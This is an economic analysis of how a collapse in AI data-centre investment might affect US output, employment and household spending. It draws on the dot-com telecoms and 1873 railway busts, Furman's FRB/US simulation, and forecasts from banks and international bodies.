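Chinn estimates on Econbrowser that shares and mutual funds made up 31% of households' net worth in the autumn of 2026, compared with 26% in 2000. Bigot and Espic put shares at nearly 40% of US households' gross wealth in 2025, against 15% in France. Gross wealth doesn't subtract debts, so their percentage ought to be lower than Chinn's if both estimates defined shares the same way. They must be counting more kinds of shareholding.

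Greater share ownership may explain why Mitra and Rapach find that consumption now responds more strongly to the stock market, while Beach and colleagues find that households spend fewer cents of each dollar of wealth. If people own many more shares than they used to, a 10% fall in prices costs them more dollars, and they can cut their total spending by more even though they cut it by less for each dollar lost.

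Concentrated share ownership would limit the effect on spending, since the people with the most to lose are the least likely to change their habits. The effect also depends on how much of total consumption comes from them. Chakrabarti (2026), at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that the gap in retail spending between groups of Americans partly mirrors a gap in financial wealth, and asks whether a market correction would hurt retail spending. Klein (2025) thinks such fears are misplaced. He finds that richer consumers were contributing no more than usual to spending growth, and that Americans at all income levels were in their best financial shape in decades.

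People who own no shares could still lose income. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that a 20% rise in share prices increases the country's total pay by at least 1.7%, unless the central bank acts to offset it. If a fall has the opposite effect, shareholders would eat out less, for example, and restaurant staff would lose hours and spend less themselves. The central bank could reduce these losses by cutting interest rates.

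### Delays, and gains that nobody spent

Households would make these cuts gradually. Suppose they close a quarter of the remaining gap between their spending and their new target every three months, a rate chosen only for illustration. After a $3 trillion loss, they would have cut spending by an annual rate of $20 billion after three months and $55 billion after a year. If share prices recovered within a few months, many people would hardly have changed their plans.

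Events in 2022 give some support to the view that spending responds slowly or weakly to falling share prices. The value of households' shares fell by $7.8 trillion in the second quarter. At 2.7 cents of annual spending for each dollar lost, that should eventually have reduced spending by $210 billion a year. Consumption kept growing, although people still had savings left from the pandemic.

A fall in share prices may reduce spending by more than an equal rise would increase it. Bigot and Espic warn that lenders might cut back and households lose confidence at the same time, and Chinn expects a disorderly fall in markets to create uncertainty, which itself reduces spending. Economists often assume that gains and losses have equal effects, and Furman notes that FRB/US, the Federal Reserve staff's model of the US economy, is "basically symmetric" in this way.

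But losses could also reduce spending less if households never spent their gains. Furman observes that consumption is not an especially large share of GDP, even though stock market wealth has risen enormously in five years. A family that did not spend more as its portfolio rose has no extra spending to cut if prices fall back to their earlier level.

Baker suggests that people spent the gains on buying homes, which the national accounts count as investment rather than consumption. The accounts measure homeowners' housing consumption by what it would cost to rent the same home. Since the pandemic, the cost of buying has risen about 20% more than rents. The rental value of owner-occupied homes in the accounts is $2.65 trillion a year, so Baker adds 20%, or $530 billion, to consumption. That brings the wealth effect much closer to 3 cents.

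Baker calls this speculative, and $530 billion is probably too high because the estimate applies the 20% to every homeowner, including the many who bought before prices rose and whose mortgage payments have barely changed. But if some shareholders did use their gains to buy expensive houses, a fall in share prices would also leave fewer people buying homes. Families who own a house but few shares could then lose wealth too. Beach and colleagues estimate that people cut their spending about five times as much for each dollar they lose on housing as for each dollar lost on shares.

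## What earlier investment busts did to the economy

Jefferies used the telecoms bust of the early 2000s, part of the wider dot-com bust, as its precedent. American companies had bought enormous amounts of computers, software and network equipment in the late 1990s, then cut back sharply. Output fell only slightly in the recession that followed, but employment kept falling for more than two years.

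### The boom and bust of 1997 to 2003

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the telecoms boom from 1997 and attributes it to new technology and new regulation. Both made the industry's future hard to predict, and forecasts at the time turned out badly wrong. According to Doms, in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, American businesses spent $402 billion on computers, software and communications equipment in 2000, three times as much as in 1990. The 2000 total was a little over 4% of GDP.

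The investment boom was most extreme among telephone companies. Each year they normally bought new equipment worth 15% to 20% of what they already had, but in 2000 they bought almost 33%. McCarthy, in *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, calculated that to justify this spending, they would have had to expect their profits to grow by 8.7% to 10.1% a year after inflation, up from 3.5%. McCarthy considered such growth extraordinary for so mature an industry, and the companies' expectations proved wrong. Wachter and Wachter infer the AI companies' expectations from their spending in much the same way.

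Spending on all three kinds of technology fell by 17% in 2001, before adjusting for price changes. It levelled off in 2002 and rose by 15% in 2003. Spending on communications equipment fell further, by 21% in 2001 and another 10% in 2002. McCarthy's figures show how the wider fall in equipment spending affected growth. They compare the last quarter of each year with the same quarter a year earlier, and the bottom row is the difference between the two rows above it.

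| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in equipment and software investment | 14.9% | 9.7% | 5.2% | −8.8% | 3.3% |
| Real GDP growth | 4.8% | 4.3% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Points from equipment and software | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| Points from everything else | 3.5 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

The recession lasted from March to November 2001. Estimates published in 2003 showed GDP falling for three quarters in a row, but later revisions no longer showed it falling for even two in a row. GDP fell by 0.3% from peak to trough, compared with 4% after the financial crisis of 2008, according to S&P Global's *Bubble Trouble?* (2025). GDP passed its old peak within five quarters.

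Workers had a much harder time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm payroll employment has risen by 4.6 million since its recent low* puts the fall in jobs at about 2.7 million between March 2001 and August 2003. Roughly half of that fall came after the recession had officially ended, when private employers cut 1.3 million jobs, according to Levine's *The "Jobless Recovery" From the 2001 Recession*. The Economic Policy Institute's *Labor market left behind* reports that the information sector, which includes telecoms, lost 439,000 jobs, or 12% of its workforce. Most of the job losses were in other industries.

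The Federal Reserve quickly cut its main interest rate, from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001 and to 1% by June 2003. Congress also cut taxes, though the cuts that reached households in 2001 were worth less than half a percent of GDP.

### How much of the damage came from the fall in investment?

GDP growth fell by 4.2 percentage points between 1999 and 2001. Investment in equipment and software went from adding 0.9 points to growth to subtracting 0.8. That 1.7-point swing accounted for 40% of the slowdown, though the share would be smaller if the figures allowed for imported equipment.

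Other things were going wrong at the same time. Labonte and Makinen (2003) point out in *The 2001 Economic Recession*, a report for Congress, that the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates from 4.75% to 6.5% between June 1999 and May 2000. In retrospect, they think it may have gone too far. The price of oil rose from $10 a barrel to more than $30. Exports fell by 12% in a year, partly because the dollar was strong. Companies also ran down their stocks of unsold goods, and this accounted for about two-thirds of the fall in total private investment in 2001. The attacks of 11 September probably mattered less than people assumed, because GDP started growing again in the next quarter.

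Bauer, Haltom and Rubio-Ramírez (2005) nevertheless attribute the fall in output "almost entirely" to business capital spending. This is compatible with the 40% figure. Consumer spending grew much more slowly than in the boom, which explains much of the slowdown, but it kept growing, so it can't explain why output fell. House building and purchases of durable goods such as cars also held up, which the Chicago Fed calls highly unusual for a recession. Low interest rates were part of the reason. Labonte and Makinen note that companies that already had too many computers had little reason to buy more, even with cheap loans, but households could still borrow to buy a house or a car.

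The bust was hard to explain with standard economic models, even afterwards. Doms compared technology investment with what the Federal Reserve's FRB/US model implied. The model tracked the boom fairly well until 1998, mainly because computers were getting so much cheaper. For 2001 it implied a rise of 7.9%, but investment fell by 7.8% on the data then available. Falling prices still gave companies a reason to buy, but the model had no good way to represent telephone companies realizing they had built too much.

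A commentary from CEPR, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, disputes that the recession was mild. It argues that the Federal Reserve can easily end a recession it caused by raising interest rates, because it can lower them again, whereas after a bubble bursts the economy needs a new source of demand. The job losses support this argument. But the same commentary credits the investment boom with the rapid productivity growth that followed. Higher productivity let companies meet demand with fewer workers, so it may explain some of the weakness in employment.

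### Did surplus fibre make broadband cheap?

Jefferies credits the bust with cheap broadband and the growth of online shopping, but household broadband prices hardly changed. The prices that collapsed were for long-distance lines between cities, which telecoms companies sold mostly to one another and to large businesses.

The long-distance glut was real, though its size was disputed. In June 2001 the Deseret News reported that 95% of fibre-optic lines were idle. Representatives of a fibre manufacturer argued in Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* that such figures rested on pessimistic assumptions. For example, a widely repeated estimate that networks used only 3% of their active capacity was an average, so it didn't show how much they used at busy hours. eWeek reported that the consultancy TeleChoice thought demand could use up all the fibre by 2003 or 2004, but that didn't happen.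 There was still a glut when Wired reported that the price of long-distance bandwidth had fallen by more than 90% in four years. The price of one ten-year contract for a line carrying nearly 600 calls had already fallen from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million in 2001.

According to Beckert (2002), in *Bandwidth price collapse*, network owners had expected prices to fall, and many had put double-digit annual declines into their business plans. But they had not planned for a price war on this scale.

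Greenstein and McDevitt's *Evidence of a Modest Price Decline in US Broadband Services* (2010) finds that home broadband prices fell by only 3% to 10% from 2004 to 2009, even after adjusting for better service. Prices could have fallen before then. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) reported that high-speed connections had become almost two-thirds cheaper in three years, but that probably refers to business lines.

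Cheap capacity between cities did little for homes without a fast local connection. Fordahl (2002), in *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame*, noted that fibre connections to homes and businesses were still scarce, even as the long-distance operator Global Crossing went bankrupt. The surplus was also smaller within cities than between them. Cable and telephone companies had to upgrade the last stretch to each house, and few of them faced much competition there.

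Household broadband spread from 4.4% of US homes in 2000 to 63.5% in 2009, according to strategy+business' *The Stagnant Price of Bandwidth*, which must have helped online shops. Cheap long-distance capacity probably contributed to broadband's spread by letting internet providers carry far more traffic without raising their prices. But that spread took most of a decade, longer than any other step, and Jefferies' short account leaves it out.

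The investors who had paid for the cables got little of the benefit. Noam (2006) reports that the telecoms industry worldwide built up more than $1 trillion of debt and lost $4 trillion of share value. Its capital spending halved, and its equipment makers collapsed. The industry stabilised only in 2004. *The Broadband Bonus* (Greenstein and McDevitt, 2009) estimates that by 2006 the switch to broadband was giving American households $4.8 billion to $6.7 billion of value beyond what they paid for it. That estimate excludes gains to businesses, but it is small compared with the industry's losses.

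### Could surplus chips do the same for AI?

Cheap computing would reach its users much faster than cheap fibre did, because nobody would have to dig up streets to deliver it. Anyone with a phone can already use a chatbot, and a cloud company with idle chips can cut its prices immediately.

How long a surplus lasts depends on how fast demand grows. If only a twentieth of a network is in use, as the gloomiest figures for fibre implied, demand has to grow twentyfold to fill it. Over the 25-year life that Jefferies gives for fibre, that takes growth of 13% a year. For chips with the same share in use, demand would have to more than double every year for four years, the longer of Jefferies' estimates for a chip's life, and the chips would be fully used only when they became obsolete. A glut of chips would probably be much smaller. If half of them were idle, demand would need to grow by 19% a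 year to use them all within four years, which is modest by the AI industry's recent standards.

Old fibre also gained capacity as the electronics attached to it improved. The Seattle Times reported that a single pair of glass strands could carry television films to 10 million homes, and that engineers expected better electronics to raise this to 2 billion. The owner would replace the equipment at each end and keep the cable. With AI, engineers keep improving the chips themselves, so an old chip falls further behind. It also needs a lot of electricity, which limits how cheaply its owner can rent it out.

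The closest equivalents to fibre are the buildings, substations and grid connections, which make up about a third of the cost of an AI campus. Some of these may also become outdated quickly. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that a server rack used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts and needed only air cooling, while an AI rack can draw 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. A grid connection should keep its value better because a new one can take years to get.

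A glut of chips could therefore make inference very cheap, but only for a few years. Businesses that relied on those prices would then depend on new chips, whose owners would want a proper return. This might not matter much if the new chips were efficient enough to keep inference cheap, but then the low prices would be due to the new chips, not the surplus.

### The railway bust of 1873

In the early 1870s Jay Cooke & Company, a Philadelphia bank, was selling bonds to pay for the Northern Pacific Railway. A financial crisis in Europe led investors there to sell American railway bonds, and soon more bonds were for sale than investors would buy. The bank had meanwhile lent heavily to the railway and couldn't get the money back. It closed on 18 September 1873.

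Depositors then rushed to take their money out of other banks, and the New York Stock Exchange shut for ten days. Banks short of cash called in loans and refused new ones, so other railways had to stop building, and businesses outside the railway industry couldn't borrow either. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, says this one lasted more than five years, until March 1879.

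The telecoms bust also began with too much building and too much debt, but it didn't bring down the banks. The San Francisco Fed's *What are the similarities and differences between the 2001 recession and the Great Depression* notes that few banks failed in connection with the 2001 recession. Krugman, quoted by McCarthy, called that recession "a classic overinvestment slump" of the kind that was normal before the Second World War. Labonte and Makinen reject comparisons with the nineteenth century, because the United States then had a gold standard, little financial regulation and, until 1913, no Federal Reserve. But those differences mostly concern how far a slump could spread, while Krugman is describing what caused it.

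For AI, the railway case makes the holders of the debt at least as important as the amount of overbuilding.

### How large is the AI buildout by comparison?

Van Nieuwerburgh compares forecast AI investment with earlier American booms. His March draft put total AI investment at $8.2 trillion. By October the forecast had risen to $10.3 trillion, or 3.63% of GDP a year, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026).

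| Boom | Period | Average investment, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI, March forecast | 2025–2032 | 2.8% |
| AI, October forecast | 2025–2032 | 3.6% |

The first four rows show actual spending, but most of the AI figure is a forecast. In the March draft, that forecast was based on projects that developers had announced or planned. The draft counted as much as 200 gigawatts of possible new capacity by 2032, but only 36 gigawatts under construction. At the draft's cost of $41 billion a gigawatt, those 36 would cost about $1.5 trillion. The forecast also grew by a quarter in about seven months, so it is probably not very precise.

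The four hyperscalers spent about $400 billion in 2025, and analysts expected them to spend $723 billion in 2026. Together that is 11% of the forecast $10.3 trillion. This count is rough because it includes some spending abroad and misses other builders, but the order of magnitude is right. To reach the forecast, the industry would have to spend about $1.5 trillion a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the 2026 level.

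If all spending stopped at the end of 2026, the $1.1 trillion would average only 0.4% of GDP over the eight years, half the telecoms figure. But Furman's estimate of current data-centre spending, 2.5% of GDP, is already slightly above the railway average and three times the telecoms average. A bust in late 2026 would therefore leave companies with a lot of spending to cut, but fewer years of surplus equipment to work through than if they kept investing until 2032.

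The AI boom looks more ordinary when measured by the rise in investment instead of its level. In October 2025, Carrier Management (2025) reported International Monetary Fund figures that put the rise in AI investment since 2022 at less than 0.4% of GDP, compared with 1.2% for the dot-com boom between 1995 and 2000. A later chart from the investment company Vanguard shows a rise of about 1.1 percentage points by the fourth year. On that chart, the rise in telecoms investment peaked at about 1.2 points and the rise in railway investment at 1.3, both after five years or more. The two sources may define AI investment differently, but the boom clearly grew a great deal between the two reports.

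### What is different now

American factories made more of the equipment in the dot-com boom than in the AI boom, according to Neil Shearing, chief economist of the consultancy Capital Economics, in EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). He expects an AI bust to hurt Taiwan and South Korea more than the United States. If data-centre spending halved, as telecoms investment did, the direct loss of US output would be about $105 billion, or 0.3% of GDP, on Furman's figures. In 2001 the fall in investment in equipment and software took 0.8 percentage points off growth, before allowing for imports.

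AI equipment also wears out sooner, so spending on it might recover faster than spending on communications equipment, which took until 2003 to start growing again.

Unlike Global Crossing, which had little to fall back on when bandwidth prices collapsed, the biggest AI spenders have other profitable businesses, such as Alphabet's search engine. That income does more to keep the companies solvent than to keep them investing. The established telephone companies also had steady income, yet spending in their industry went from a record surge to a slump within a year. The hyperscalers' free cash flow is also shrinking, which leaves them less protection than before.

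Other differences make a bust more dangerous now. Consumer spending grew an average of 2.5% a year in 2001 and 2002 despite the fall in share prices, but Americans now have more of their wealth in shares. The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand* calculates that a fall as large as the dot-com one would cut household wealth by 8% and spending by 1.6% of GDP, far more than the loss from lower AI investment. S&P Global adds that governments have less room to respond. In 2000 the United States had a budget surplus of about 2% of GDP, and over the next three years it loosened its budget by around 7% of GDP, not counting interest payments. Caldwell is more confident about the Federal Reserve and thinks the worst case would resemble 2001.

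This evidence comes from very few cases. Labonte and Makinen count ten American recessions between the Second World War and 2003, and only the last followed a technology boom like this one. Oil prices spiked before nine of the ten, so even that case doesn't isolate the effect of investment. The railway bust happened under a different monetary system. The highway boom had no bust of this kind, perhaps because the government paid for it largely out of fuel taxes and had no shareholders who might panic. The two busts had little in common except overbuilding. They show that a collapse in investment may end in a brief dip or a five-year depression, but two cases are too few to estimate the odds of either.

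## What economic models and forecasters predict if AI investment falls

Economists use models to estimate how badly a fall in AI investment would hurt the economy. They describe the economy in equations, change the amount of AI investment, and calculate what happens to output, jobs and interest rates. A model can combine opposing effects, such as shareholders spending less while cheaper loans help people buy homes.

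### Furman's simulation of the boom

In November 2026 Furman simulated the data-centre boom with FRB/US, the model that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. It has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets. Economists estimated about 60 of them from decades of data.

Furman compared the actual economy with a hypothetical one without the boom, in which spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre buildings continued on its 2015–2022 trend. Actual spending began to exceed that trend in mid-2024, and by the third quarter of 2026 the excess had reached 1.3% of GDP. That is about half of all data-centre spending, and Furman assumed that 75% of it went on imports.

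He also assumed that the Federal Reserve would follow the model's standard rule, raising its interest rate when inflation is too high or the economy is producing more than it can sustain, and lowering it in the opposite cases. The rule is "inertial", meaning the rate moves only part of the way to the prescribed level each quarter. If conditions called for a cut from 5% to 3%, the Fed would take many months to complete it.

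People in this version of the model base their expectations on patterns in past data, so they don't predict a boom from what AI can do or foresee a bust.

| Scenario | Effect on GDP | Effect on the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Buildout alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Buildout and stock boom so far | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Buildout alone, if it levels off at 1.6% of GDP, end of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
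| Buildout alone, if it keeps growing by 0.5% of GDP a year, end of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

The 0.3% is close to what simple arithmetic gives, since a quarter of the extra spending stayed in the United States and a quarter of 1.3% is 0.33%. Data-centre builders also spent their wages, which should have raised GDP further, but higher interest rates reduced house building and other investment by about the same amount.

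In this model, the rise in share prices added roughly another 0.3% to GDP, as much as all the construction and equipment did. Another economist, Mark Zandi, estimated the combined effect at 0.7 points, according to Raw Story's *‘Terrifies me’* (2026).

### Running the boom backwards

In FRB/US, positive and negative shocks of the same size have nearly equal and opposite effects, so Furman estimates a bust by reversing the boom and making it happen faster. If data-centre spending returned to its old trend and the AI gains in share prices disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second. Together, these losses slightly exceed the 0.6% gained so far, probably because the buildout was still growing when he wrote.

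Forecasters expected the economy to grow 2.2% in 2027, according to *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (Pringle, 2026). If growth were half a point lower, it would be 1.7%. If unemployment also reversed its 0.3-point fall, roughly half a million more people would be out of work. Furman calls this "nothing resembling a recession".

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a bust would be the boom in reverse. In the reversed boom, share prices fall only to where they would have been without AI. Frightened investors might sell at well below that, as many did after 2000. Lenders also had time to judge each project as the AI gains built up over several years, but in a panic they might refuse good and bad borrowers alike. Furman's bust includes lower investment and lower share prices but no such panic. In a panic, a Federal Reserve rate cut would be little help to a builder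 who could not get a loan at any interest rate.

Furman writes that this is "just one model, not the definitive truth", and questions whether its mild bust is the right prediction. In *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), a published conversation, he says he changes his mind from day to day about whether AI is a bubble. He recalls calling Tesla a bubble in 2017, after which its shares rose about 2,000%.

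Furman fears the effect on jobs most. Raw Story reports that he told Krugman companies might use a recession to replace workers with AI and never rehire them. In FRB/US, a fall in demand raises unemployment until demand recovers. If companies had meanwhile learned to do without the workers, output could recover while many of them remained out of work. Furman's simulation cannot show this because it leaves out AI's effects on productivity.

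### Other forecasters mostly expect a slowdown

Capital Economics expects AI investment to rise more slowly in 2027 and then fall by about 10% in 2028. In *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*, Ma (2026) explains the reasoning of the firm's chief economic adviser, Vicky Redwood. She calculates that the industry's yearly revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify the planned spending. She thinks this is possible, but only if AI disrupts businesses and jobs far more quickly than it has so far.

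Redwood estimates that rising AI investment added 0.3 percentage points to US growth in 2025, a contribution that would disappear if the investment levelled off. The 10% cut in 2028 might then take another 0.1% off GDP. She also expects the S&P 500 to be 17% below its October 2026 peak at the end of 2027, and thinks the fall would reduce household spending enough to lower GDP by about 0.4%.

Together these losses come to about 0.8% of GDP, close to Furman's 0.75%, although Redwood assumes a far smaller cut in investment. The often-quoted 0.3 points is therefore less than half the damage Capital Economics expects. Taiwan would lose about three points of growth in 2027 and South Korea one.

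The consultancy thinks a gradual decline is more likely than a collapse. Redwood points out that the hyperscalers would still have to replace worn-out equipment, and that none of them wants to drop out of a race whose winner may take most of the market. Her colleague Stephen Brown adds that data centres take so long to build that work on existing projects would continue after companies stopped planning new ones. EconoTimes reports that his view depends on demand for AI services staying firm. It would therefore not apply to a bust caused by weak demand.

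Morningstar's Caldwell thinks the loss of demand would be small enough for the Federal Reserve to offset by cutting interest rates. He notes that technology shares fell in the month to early November while other shares rose. Investors would probably have sold both if they had expected a recession.

Chinn reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. Lower investment reduces spending elsewhere in the economy, while lower imports increase it. If these effects are about the same size per dollar, the end of the boom would be "close to a wash" for GDP, leaving aside share prices. Consumption had grown 2.5% over the previous year, so he doubts that the $3 trillion stock market loss of early November would be enough to stop economic growth.

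Barclays is more worried about what a collapse would do. Its research chairman, Ajay Rajadhyaksha, writes that strong consumer spending and company profits would be "irrelevant" if investors really were abandoning AI. In that case he expects share prices to fall and consumers to cut back, but he does not think investors are abandoning AI. MarketWatch's *If the AI trade unwinds, other pillars holding up the U.S. economy* (2026) reports that Barclays sees a correction and forecasts 2.4% US growth. Rajadhyaksha expects overbuilding to become a problem eventually, though not in 2027. Commenting on the Democrats' midterm victory, he wrote that some delays to data-centre construction might even help technology companies by making overbuilding less likely.

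Other banks hold similar views. JPMorgan forecasts a benign slowdown in AI spending in 2027, but compares the economy to a single-engine aircraft, in which any engine trouble is a serious worry. Bank of America's economists think a collapse in AI capital spending would hurt shares, consumption and jobs, and force the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. Both accounts come from 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

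Federal Reserve staff have also started to model a bust. On 16 November its chair, Kevin Warsh, described three scenarios. In the first, AI raises productivity and most people benefit. In the second, AI raises productivity but destroys jobs faster than workers can find new ones. In the third, the returns on AI disappoint, share prices fall and unemployment rises. Warsh stressed that these were not forecasts, and 观察者网's *美联储主席警告* (2026) gives no figures for any of them.

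### Larger shocks in international scenarios

The International Monetary Fund warned in October that weaker AI investment or profits could hurt assets linked to the industry, EconoTimes reports. In December, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, estimated the effects of a broader shock in which energy prices stay high, share prices fall further around the world, and investors demand more compensation for risk. Global growth would be about 0.7 percentage points lower in 2027, according to Yicai's *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (2026), and 0.6 points lower in 2028, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OECD lifts 2026 global growth to 3.2%* (2026). The OECD had forecast 3.3% for both years. Some of the loss comes from high energy prices, so the full 0.7 points can't be attributed to an AI bust.

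Bloomberg's scenario is closer to Jefferies' own. In it, US share prices fall by 20%, uncertainty rises sharply, companies pay more to borrow, and data-centre investment pauses. Ana Galvao of Bloomberg told Yicai that this would reduce global GDP by 1.3%, or about $1.6 trillion, in the first year and bring US growth almost to a halt. The loss could be larger if banks had trouble operating.

| Forecaster | AI investment | Share prices | Result |
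|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | Returns to its 2015–2022 trend, a cut of about half | AI gains disappear | US growth 0.5 points lower in the first year, 0.25 in the second |
| Capital Economics, in Ma | Slower growth in 2027, then a 10% fall in 2028 | S&P 500 ends 2027 at 17% below its peak | 0.3 points from slower investment, 0.1% of GDP from the later fall, 0.4% from shares |
| Morningstar, by Caldwell | A spending crunch of unstated size | No figure | Recession unlikely; at worst, one like 2001 |
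| Barclays, in MarketWatch | Collapse, which it does not expect | Large fall, no figure | Consumers cut back; no estimate for GDP |
| Bank of America, in 凤凰网 | Collapse | Fall, no figure | Higher risk of recession; rate cuts |
| Federal Reserve staff, in 观察者网 | Returns disappoint | Fall, no figure | Slower growth and higher unemployment |
| IMF, in EconoTimes | Weaker investment or profits | AI-linked assets suffer | No estimate for GDP |
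| OECD, in Yicai and AIAIAI.FYI | No separate figure | Further global fall, with high energy prices | Global growth 0.7 points lower in 2027, 0.6 in 2028 |
| Bloomberg, in Yicai | Pause in data-centre building | US shares fall 20% | US growth near zero; global GDP down 1.3% |

If Bloomberg started from a forecast close to 2.2%, its scenario lowers US growth by about two percentage points in a year, four times Furman's half point.

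Part of the gap comes from the size of the shock. Stopping all data-centre investment would directly remove about $210 billion of US output, or 0.6% of GDP. If households own $60 trillion of shares, a 20% fall in share prices would cost them about $12 trillion. If they eventually cut annual spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $324 billion less a year, or about 1% of GDP. The two effects add up to 1.6% of GDP, but households would take more than a year to make the full cut. If they cut spending by only 1 cent per dollar, the total would be about 1%.

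Most of the rest probably comes from the higher borrowing costs and the uncertainty, which Furman leaves out. Whether an AI bust means a mild slowdown or near-zero growth therefore depends largely on how lenders and investors behave. Economists know much less about that than about how much of a data centre is imported.

The share-price assumptions are also fairly mild. Mitra and Rapach start with a 25% fall in the S&P 500 and go up to 50%, while Capital Economics assumes a 17% fall and Bloomberg assumes 20%.

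### How lost confidence could cause a crash by itself

In most of these forecasts, investment falls because companies earn too little from AI or lenders grow nervous. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) presents a model in which investors can cause a crash just by losing confidence, even if the technology is as good as they had thought.

A small example shows how this could work. Suppose a data centre earns $10 million a year indefinitely and costs $150 million to build. Its value to an investor is

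value = yearly income ÷ required return

An investor who requires a return of 5% a year would value the data centre at $200 million and build it, while one who requires 10% would value the same data centre, with the same customers, at $100 million and not build it.

In Caballero's model, the return investors require depends on how wealthy the owners of capital are. Wealthier owners save a larger share of what they have, which raises demand for investments, so investors accept a lower return. A lower required return raises the value of existing assets and makes the owners wealthier still, so high valuations can sustain themselves. Low valuations can persist too, because poorer owners save less and investors then require a higher return. Economists call each of these self-sustaining outcomes an equilibrium.

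This loop would be weaker with ordinary machines, because returns fall as a company buys more of them. A delivery company with five drivers, for example, gains little from a tenth van. AI can do some of the work of people, so buying more of it is a bit like getting extra drivers along with the vans. Returns then fall more slowly, and most of the gains go to the owners of capital, who save more of them.

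The economy can't build up a large stock of AI equipment at once, because building quickly is costly, so valuations have to stay high while companies are building. If enough investors begin to expect a fall, that expectation alone can cause one. They sell, the owners become poorer, and saving drops. The required return in the example might then rise from 5% back to 10%, and the data centre would no longer be worth building.

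Caballero calls the boom rational but fragile. He shows that such a crash is possible, but not how likely it is or how much output would be lost. Bond yields also provide some evidence against the funding loop. If extra saving had been the main force in 2026, interest rates should have fallen during the boom, but the ten-year government bond yield rose by 1.2 percentage points between January and early October. Shareholders may still have accepted lower returns over that period, since government debt and AI shares carry very different risks.

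Caballero's model exposes a limit of Furman's simulation. People in Furman's version of FRB/US learn only from past data, so they cannot all lose confidence at once unless the economist running the model adds that shock. Furman's simulated economy later returns to its old trend, while Caballero's ends up with much less capital than it would otherwise have had. Most of that loss would come after the first two years, the period forecasters usually report.

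### The case for something worse than 2001

Jeremy Stein bases his bet that an AI bust would do more damage than the dot-com bust on the guarantees between companies. Aswath Damodaran gives a related reason in The Decoder's *NYU finance professor Damodaran warns an AI crash could hit harder*. AI companies need far more physical infrastructure than dot-com companies did and have borrowed much of the money for it, so the losses in a crash would reach people who never bought AI shares.

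The debt could also make a fall in chip prices worse. Yicai reports that, according to the OECD, the computing power a dollar buys in the most advanced AI chips has risen 49% a year. At that rate, a buyer could match a two-year-old chip's computing power for about 45% of its original price (1 ÷ 1.49²). Scarcity kept old chips valuable in 2026, but in a glut their prices could drop towards that level. A company that had borrowed against them might then be unable to renew its loans, and would have to sell chips as prices fell.

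Simone Lenzu of the New York Fed describes another way losses could spread in *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026). The same insurers, asset managers and pension funds own AI companies' bonds, securities backed by data-centre rents, and privately arranged loans. All of these could lose value at once if expectations for AI changed, even though they look like separate investments.

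Michael Pearce, chief US economist at Oxford Economics, is more concerned about jobs. Companies tend to reorganise their staff during downturns, Pringle reports, and Pearce thinks they have "barely begun" to do so for AI. He adds that after the 2001 recession, unemployment did not return to its 2000 low until 2018.

GDP fell only 0.3% in the 2001 recession, though, so a bust "worse than the dot-com bust" could reduce output by several times as much and still be milder than most recessions. Stein's bet is therefore compatible with Caldwell's view that any recession would be mild, although job losses like those that followed the dot-com boom would be harder to call mild.

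### Could the Federal Reserve cut interest rates?

In late 2026 the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates. In the bank outlooks that 凤凰网 summarises, most economists expected two or three more increases within four months. They also expected core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, to be between 2.4% and 2.7% at the end of 2027, still above the 2% target.

Lenzu describes a dilemma in which AI spending pushes up the prices of goods such as memory chips and electricity before AI has made the economy much more productive. Higher interest rates would restrain those prices but might also bring down share prices that depend on profits far in the future. If the Federal Reserve held back to protect the markets, inflation and borrowing could keep rising. In the 1990s its chairman, Alan Greenspan, resisted early rate rises because he believed, correctly, that computers were making the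 economy more productive, but share prices still crashed.

A bust would make it easier for the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. Data-centre builders would stop competing for chips, electricity and electricians, removing one source of inflation just as the economy needed cheaper loans. Each rate increase before the bust would also leave the Fed more room to cut. This supports Caldwell's view, but the argument would fail in the OECD's scenario, where energy prices stay high while share prices fall, because rate cuts would then risk adding to inflation that the bust had not removed.

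Rate cuts also take time to work, and Lenzu cites the economist Milton Friedman's warning about their "long and variable lags". Companies could cancel equipment orders within weeks, while a family with a cheaper mortgage might wait a year for a new house. Mortgage rates were close to 7% in late 2026 and few people were moving, so cheaper loans might eventually release a lot of delayed demand for housing.

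Furman's estimate of a half-point loss already accounts for the interest rate cuts that the model's rule prescribes. The Federal Reserve could make the loss smaller only by cutting faster than that. If worries about inflation made it cut more slowly, the loss would be larger.

### Could the government spend more?

Public debt was already above 100% of GDP. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, told Krugman that the deficit was above 6% of GDP. If the budget loosened by about 7% of GDP, as it did after the dot-com bust, the deficit would reach around 13%.

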